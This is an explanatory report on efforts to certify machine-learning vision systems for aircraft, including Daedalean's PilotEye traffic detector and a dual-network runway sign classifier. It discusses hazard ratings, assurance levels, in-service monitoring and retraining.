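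Conventional software cuts each 12-megapixel camera picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A convolutional network draws a box around every aircraft it finds and classifies it, for example as a drone or rotorcraft. A conventional tracker links the boxes from successive pictures and reports each aircraft's position and time to collision, for example once a second. The detector supplements the traffic equipment already on board.

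The detector operates at least 300 feet above the ground, in good visibility, from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset. These hours exclude much, but not all, low-sun flying. In Oslo in late December, the sun never rises more than about 7° above the horizon, so it is low for the whole permitted period. A limit on the sun's elevation would be safer.

The project's functional hazard assessment lists the ways in which the system can fail and rates the harm of each:

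| Failure | Pilot uses the display | Aircraft flies itself |
|---|---|---|
| The detector stops and gives a warning | Minor | Minor, or Hazardous if another aircraft is a threat |
| It stops without warning, with no threat nearby | Major | Hazardous |
| It stops without warning, with a threat nearby | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| It gives wrong information that nobody notices | Major, or Hazardous with a threat nearby | Catastrophic |

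In the last case, an aircraft that flies itself might pitch down close to the ground. The assessment also rates the detector's failure to switch off below 300 feet as Major, because alerts about traffic on the ground could distract the crew during take-off or landing.

These ratings assume that air traffic control gives no help, which is cautious. They also assume that pilots stay as alert to traffic as they would be without the display, which is optimistic given the risk of automation bias. An applicant could test the second assumption in a simulator by measuring how often pilots look outside with and without the display.

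The next step is normally a fault tree, which divides the permitted failure rate among the camera, network, tracker and monitor. The public edition omits the fault tree and the development assurance levels for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot tell what error rate the project allowed for the network.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) assigns a runway detector DAL C and a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. Demonstrating that probability by testing alone would take about 30,000 independent failure-free approaches. The developers deliberately trained the network on every runway it would encounter, which they call healthy overfitting. This is reasonable for an operator with a fixed list of airports, but good results on those runways are not evidence that the detector will work on a new one.

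Cima and colleagues did not settle how to handle changes after approval, such as retraining, or how to scale the demands to the risk. They still considered the guidance sufficient for companies to submit the first applications.

### PilotEye and Ailumina Vista

Daedalean developed its traffic detector into two products, PilotEye for fixed-wing aircraft and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. Daedalean and Avidyne, a US avionics manufacturer, started PilotEye as a joint project. In December 2021, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, the approval needed to modify an existing aircraft model, with EASA validating the project at the same time. According to Daedalean, the FAA responded in April 2022 with an Issue Paper and EASA with a Certification Review Item. Authorities use these documents to record how an applicant may handle a question that existing rules do not settle.

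According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne was the applicant and handled most of the hardware, while Daedalean was responsible for the algorithms, the software and one programmable chip. Daedalean's staff tracked every piece of training and test data from its source through labelling. They also wrote hundreds of test scenarios, varying the other aircraft's position and the weather, and played real, altered or simulated video into the equipment on a test bench.

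These methods could reveal the conditions in which PilotEye performs poorly, but the article reports no miss rates. Aerospace Testing International reports that PilotEye can detect a Cessna 172 at two miles and a 9 kg drone at a few hundred yards. Two miles gives the pilots of two light aircraft approaching each other at a combined 220 knots about 28 seconds. The two-mile figure does not show how often PilotEye misses a Cessna at that distance, or whether it does worse when the Cessna is below the horizon.

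The authorities examine such a project in four audits, which normally cover planning, development, verification and final compliance. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* reported in mid-2025 that the target for both products was DAL C, and that FAA and EASA delegations had made several week-long visits and completed two of the audits. If the audits followed the usual order, the authorities had reviewed the plans and development work but not yet most of the test results, which would include most of the evidence on bias and robustness.

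The target date moved several times. Daedalean's early roadmap gave 2023 for the traffic detector and 2024 for a DAL B landing system that would control the aircraft in an emergency. *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* (Warwick) later reported a target of late 2024 or early 2025. *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, August 2025) quoted Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, as aiming for the end of 2025.

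The defence company Destinus then bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs, about $225 million. It had announced the completed purchase by 22 December 2025 (Destinus, 2025) and released the same announcement again on 5 January 2026 (Destinus, 2026). Destinus plans to continue the civil work, but also to use the technology in interceptors and cruise missiles. Gouverneur moved to its military programmes.

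There appears to be no public notice of approval for either product. The latest dated statement is in *Daedalean PilotEye*, published in October 2025 by AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots. By then, the technology had passed two audits and the third had begun that summer, but no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. Destinus called Daedalean's technologies "certified" in the company description in its January release but announced no approval, so their status since October 2025 is unconfirmed.

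### The Runway Sign Classifier

Researchers in Munich and at NASA's Ames Research Center built a network that finds and reads airport signs in camera images, and used it to test how far existing software standards can be applied to such networks. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel had already argued in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) that a DAL D network can meet every applicable objective of the software standard DO-178C.

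The system's requirements are in ordinary text, and the trained network serves as the detailed design from which programmers write the code. DAL D does not require the applicant to trace this design to the requirements or to measure code coverage, the two methods that do not work for a network. The applicant still has to test the code against the requirements, including with abnormal inputs.

The argument is based on a correct reading of DO-178C, but it doesn't make the network any easier to understand. A DAL D network can be certified because the standard requires less evidence when a failure would do little harm.

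The first version of the sign classifier only informs the pilot, which justifies DAL D. The second can warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without permission. To reach DAL C for this version, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, added a second network of a different design. They trained one network on images from the FlightGear simulator and the other on images from X-Plane, and had different people do the work in different programming languages. A monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both networks detect the same sign and their bounding boxes overlap enough. The researchers argue that each network then needs only DAL D, although the whole system is DAL C.

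They analysed 23 objectives that apply at DAL C but not at DAL D. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the network model instead of the final code. They justified the remaining five, including traceability and test coverage, by using two networks and a monitor.

As with any redundant networks, this justification works only if the two networks seldom make the same mistake. The researchers measured how closely the boxes agree, but not how often both networks are wrong at the same time. They also left stability, robustness and out-of-distribution detection for later work. Their study is a useful model for organising a DAL C file, but it does not show that the classifier is robust enough for DAL C.

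### Why each project limits what a failure can do

| Project | What the system does | Level | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA and Daedalean study, advisory use | Shows traffic to the pilot | Not public | The pilot keeps looking out, and other traffic equipment remains |
| PilotEye and Ailumina Vista | Show traffic to the pilot | DAL C (target) | The pilot decides what to do |
| Sign classifier, first version | Shows signs to the pilot | DAL D | The pilot watches the signs and keeps control |
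| Sign classifier, second version | Warns or brakes | DAL C | A monitor blocks the output if two networks disagree |
| Runway detector (2023) | Finds the runway on approach | DAL C | It is used only on runways seen in training |

The pilot is the main protection in the advisory systems. Limiting how critical these systems are also means the applicant does not have to provide evidence that nobody knows how to produce. In *EASA Closes In on First AI System Certifications*, Dubois likewise expected the first approvals to be for runway overrun alerting and then traffic detection, both of which can leave control with the crew.

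PilotEye targets DAL C, but the EASA and Daedalean hazard table lists an unannounced failure with a threat nearby as Hazardous, which normally calls for the stricter DAL B. This may be partly because the FAA accepts lower levels for the smallest aeroplanes. An assessor should ask for the full reasoning, because the same detector could need a higher level in a larger aircraft.

Most of these protections disappear when the system controls the aircraft directly. The researchers assign DAL B or A to a version of the sign classifier that would support fully autonomous taxiing. Aerospace Testing International reports that PilotEye's makers intend to connect it to an autopilot eventually. Some failures could then be reclassified from Hazardous to Catastrophic.

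### Recording and assessment in service

A test campaign covers a few aircraft for a limited time, so a fleet in service will encounter airports, seasons and maintenance practices that were not tested. Approval therefore has to include a plan for checking whether the assumptions behind it still hold. EASA's proposed rules include monitoring against measurable indicators, and *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes a method for continuous safety assurance throughout a system's life.

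Recording every picture is impractical. An uncompressed 12-megapixel colour picture takes about 36 megabytes, so ten pictures a second would fill 1.3 terabytes an hour. A recorder can keep all the tracks, alarms from monitors and software version numbers, which need little space, and save pictures only around selected events.

If the recorder saved pictures only after an alert, it would leave out the aircraft the system misses. Gouverneur told Scerri that the system already combines its camera data with ADS-B and FLARM, radio systems through which many aircraft broadcast their positions. The recorder could also save pictures whenever one of these signals places an aircraft in view and the network detects nothing. Missed gliders without a transmitter would still go unrecorded, so the operator should also save some random pictures for people to check.

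Continuous safety assessment compares these records with the rates assumed at approval. Suppose the safety case allows the detector to miss 1% of encounters with broadcasting aircraft, and the fleet records nine misses in its first 400 encounters instead of the expected four. If the true rate were 1%, there would be only about a 2% chance of nine or more misses, so the company should investigate and break down the misses by background, visibility and camera age.

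Companies that hold design approvals already have to report failures that could make an aircraft unsafe. For learned perception, they need to define what counts as a failure. A pilot will probably report a false alert that led to a sudden turn, but cannot report an aircraft that nobody noticed. Pilot reports will therefore tend to overstate false alarms and understate misses.

### Retraining and wider operating conditions

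PilotEye's network is fixed in flight, but Daedalean planned periodic updates. The company would test and validate each one, and mechanics would install it during maintenance. How much of the old evidence still counts depends on what has changed:

| Change | Do the weights change? | Evidence the applicant needs again |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new flights | Yes | Data checks, all slices, stability, robustness, monitor limits and tests on the aircraft's processor |
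| Flying until sunset | No | A revised ODD, tests in the added conditions, and monitor limits |
| Adding an infrared camera | Probably | As for retraining, plus tests of the new sensor and its failures |
| Connecting an autopilot | No | The hazard assessment, assurance level and tests of the aircraft's response |

Retraining needs the widest retest because it can change the network's behaviour in every condition. The company can run the old and new versions on recorded flights that were not used in the retraining, and examine every difference in their outputs. If the company widens the ODD without changing the weights, the old results still hold in the old conditions.

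The two kinds of change can combine. For the runway detector trained on every runway it will be used on, adding one airport widens the ODD and requires retraining, so the team also has to retest all the old runways. Adding airports in batches may reduce the retesting.

None of the projects has shown how an authority would judge a retrained model. In July 2026, five years after EASA and Daedalean had left the matter open, Military and Aerospace Electronics still described retraining as a source of new certification questions. An applicant should therefore agree with the authority on a retest plan before the first approval, including which changes need the authority's consent.

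### Signs of a weak file

The published projects suggest several warning signs for an assessor:

- The applicant chose a monitor's limit only to keep the system available. For the sign classifier, Dmitriev and colleagues set the minimum overlap between the two boxes at 0.32 so that the output would be available more than 95% of the time. Two boxes of equal size still pass if one is shifted sideways by half its width. The paper gives no share of wrong outputs that this limit would catch.
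- The image counts don't add up. The same study's data table lists 552 images by time of day but only 480 by weather, so 72 seem to have no weather label.
- A listed condition has very few images. Only 48 of the sign images show snow. Even if all 48 were independent test images and the network made no mistakes, its true error rate in snow could still be about 6%.
- A perfect score comes from one simulator. The second sign network reached 100% average precision on its test set, and its images came from X-Plane. That score may not hold for other image sources, where the LARD 2.0 detector trained only on X-Plane did poorly.
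- A statistic is impossible. The sign classifier paper gives a standard deviation of 0.54 for the overlap, which always lies between 0 and 1 and so cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. The distribution the researchers fitted implies about 0.15.
- The applicant describes robustness without numbers. AOPA reports that Daedalean's system tolerates some dirt, fog and precipitation on the lens, but does worse as visibility falls. A certification file should give the miss rate at each visibility and for each amount of dirt.
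- A severity rating depends on crew behaviour that nobody has measured, as with the pilots' alertness in the traffic detector study.

### Can low-criticality approvals lead to higher ones?

Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* describes the FAA as preferring to certify one use at a time, so that regulators learn from concrete examples. Daedalean optimistically expects the move from DAL C to DAL A to require more verification but no change in how it builds the system.

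Christensen and colleagues, in their work on safety nets, are more doubtful. They cite the sign classifier as evidence that conventional assurance can work up to DAL C for selected applications, but they consider standard verification insufficient above that level and call for methods designed for AI.

Their doubt is justified for the central argument of each file. The DAL D case relies on some objectives not applying at that level, but those objectives do apply at higher levels. The DAL C case relies on two networks failing differently, and the permitted rate of joint failures is a hundred times lower for Hazardous than for Major. A small fleet could not demonstrate the lower rate in a few years of service.

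Authorities and applicants could still learn a great deal from early approvals about tracking data, auditing labels, recording misses and handling retrained versions, which would be useful at any level. An advisory system in service would also collect images of rare conditions that would be too expensive for any test programme to seek out, provided that operators record the images and share them with the manufacturer. When Scerri asked whether Daedalean would use data collected by its customers to improve the system, Gouverneur replied that the company was not yet at that stage.
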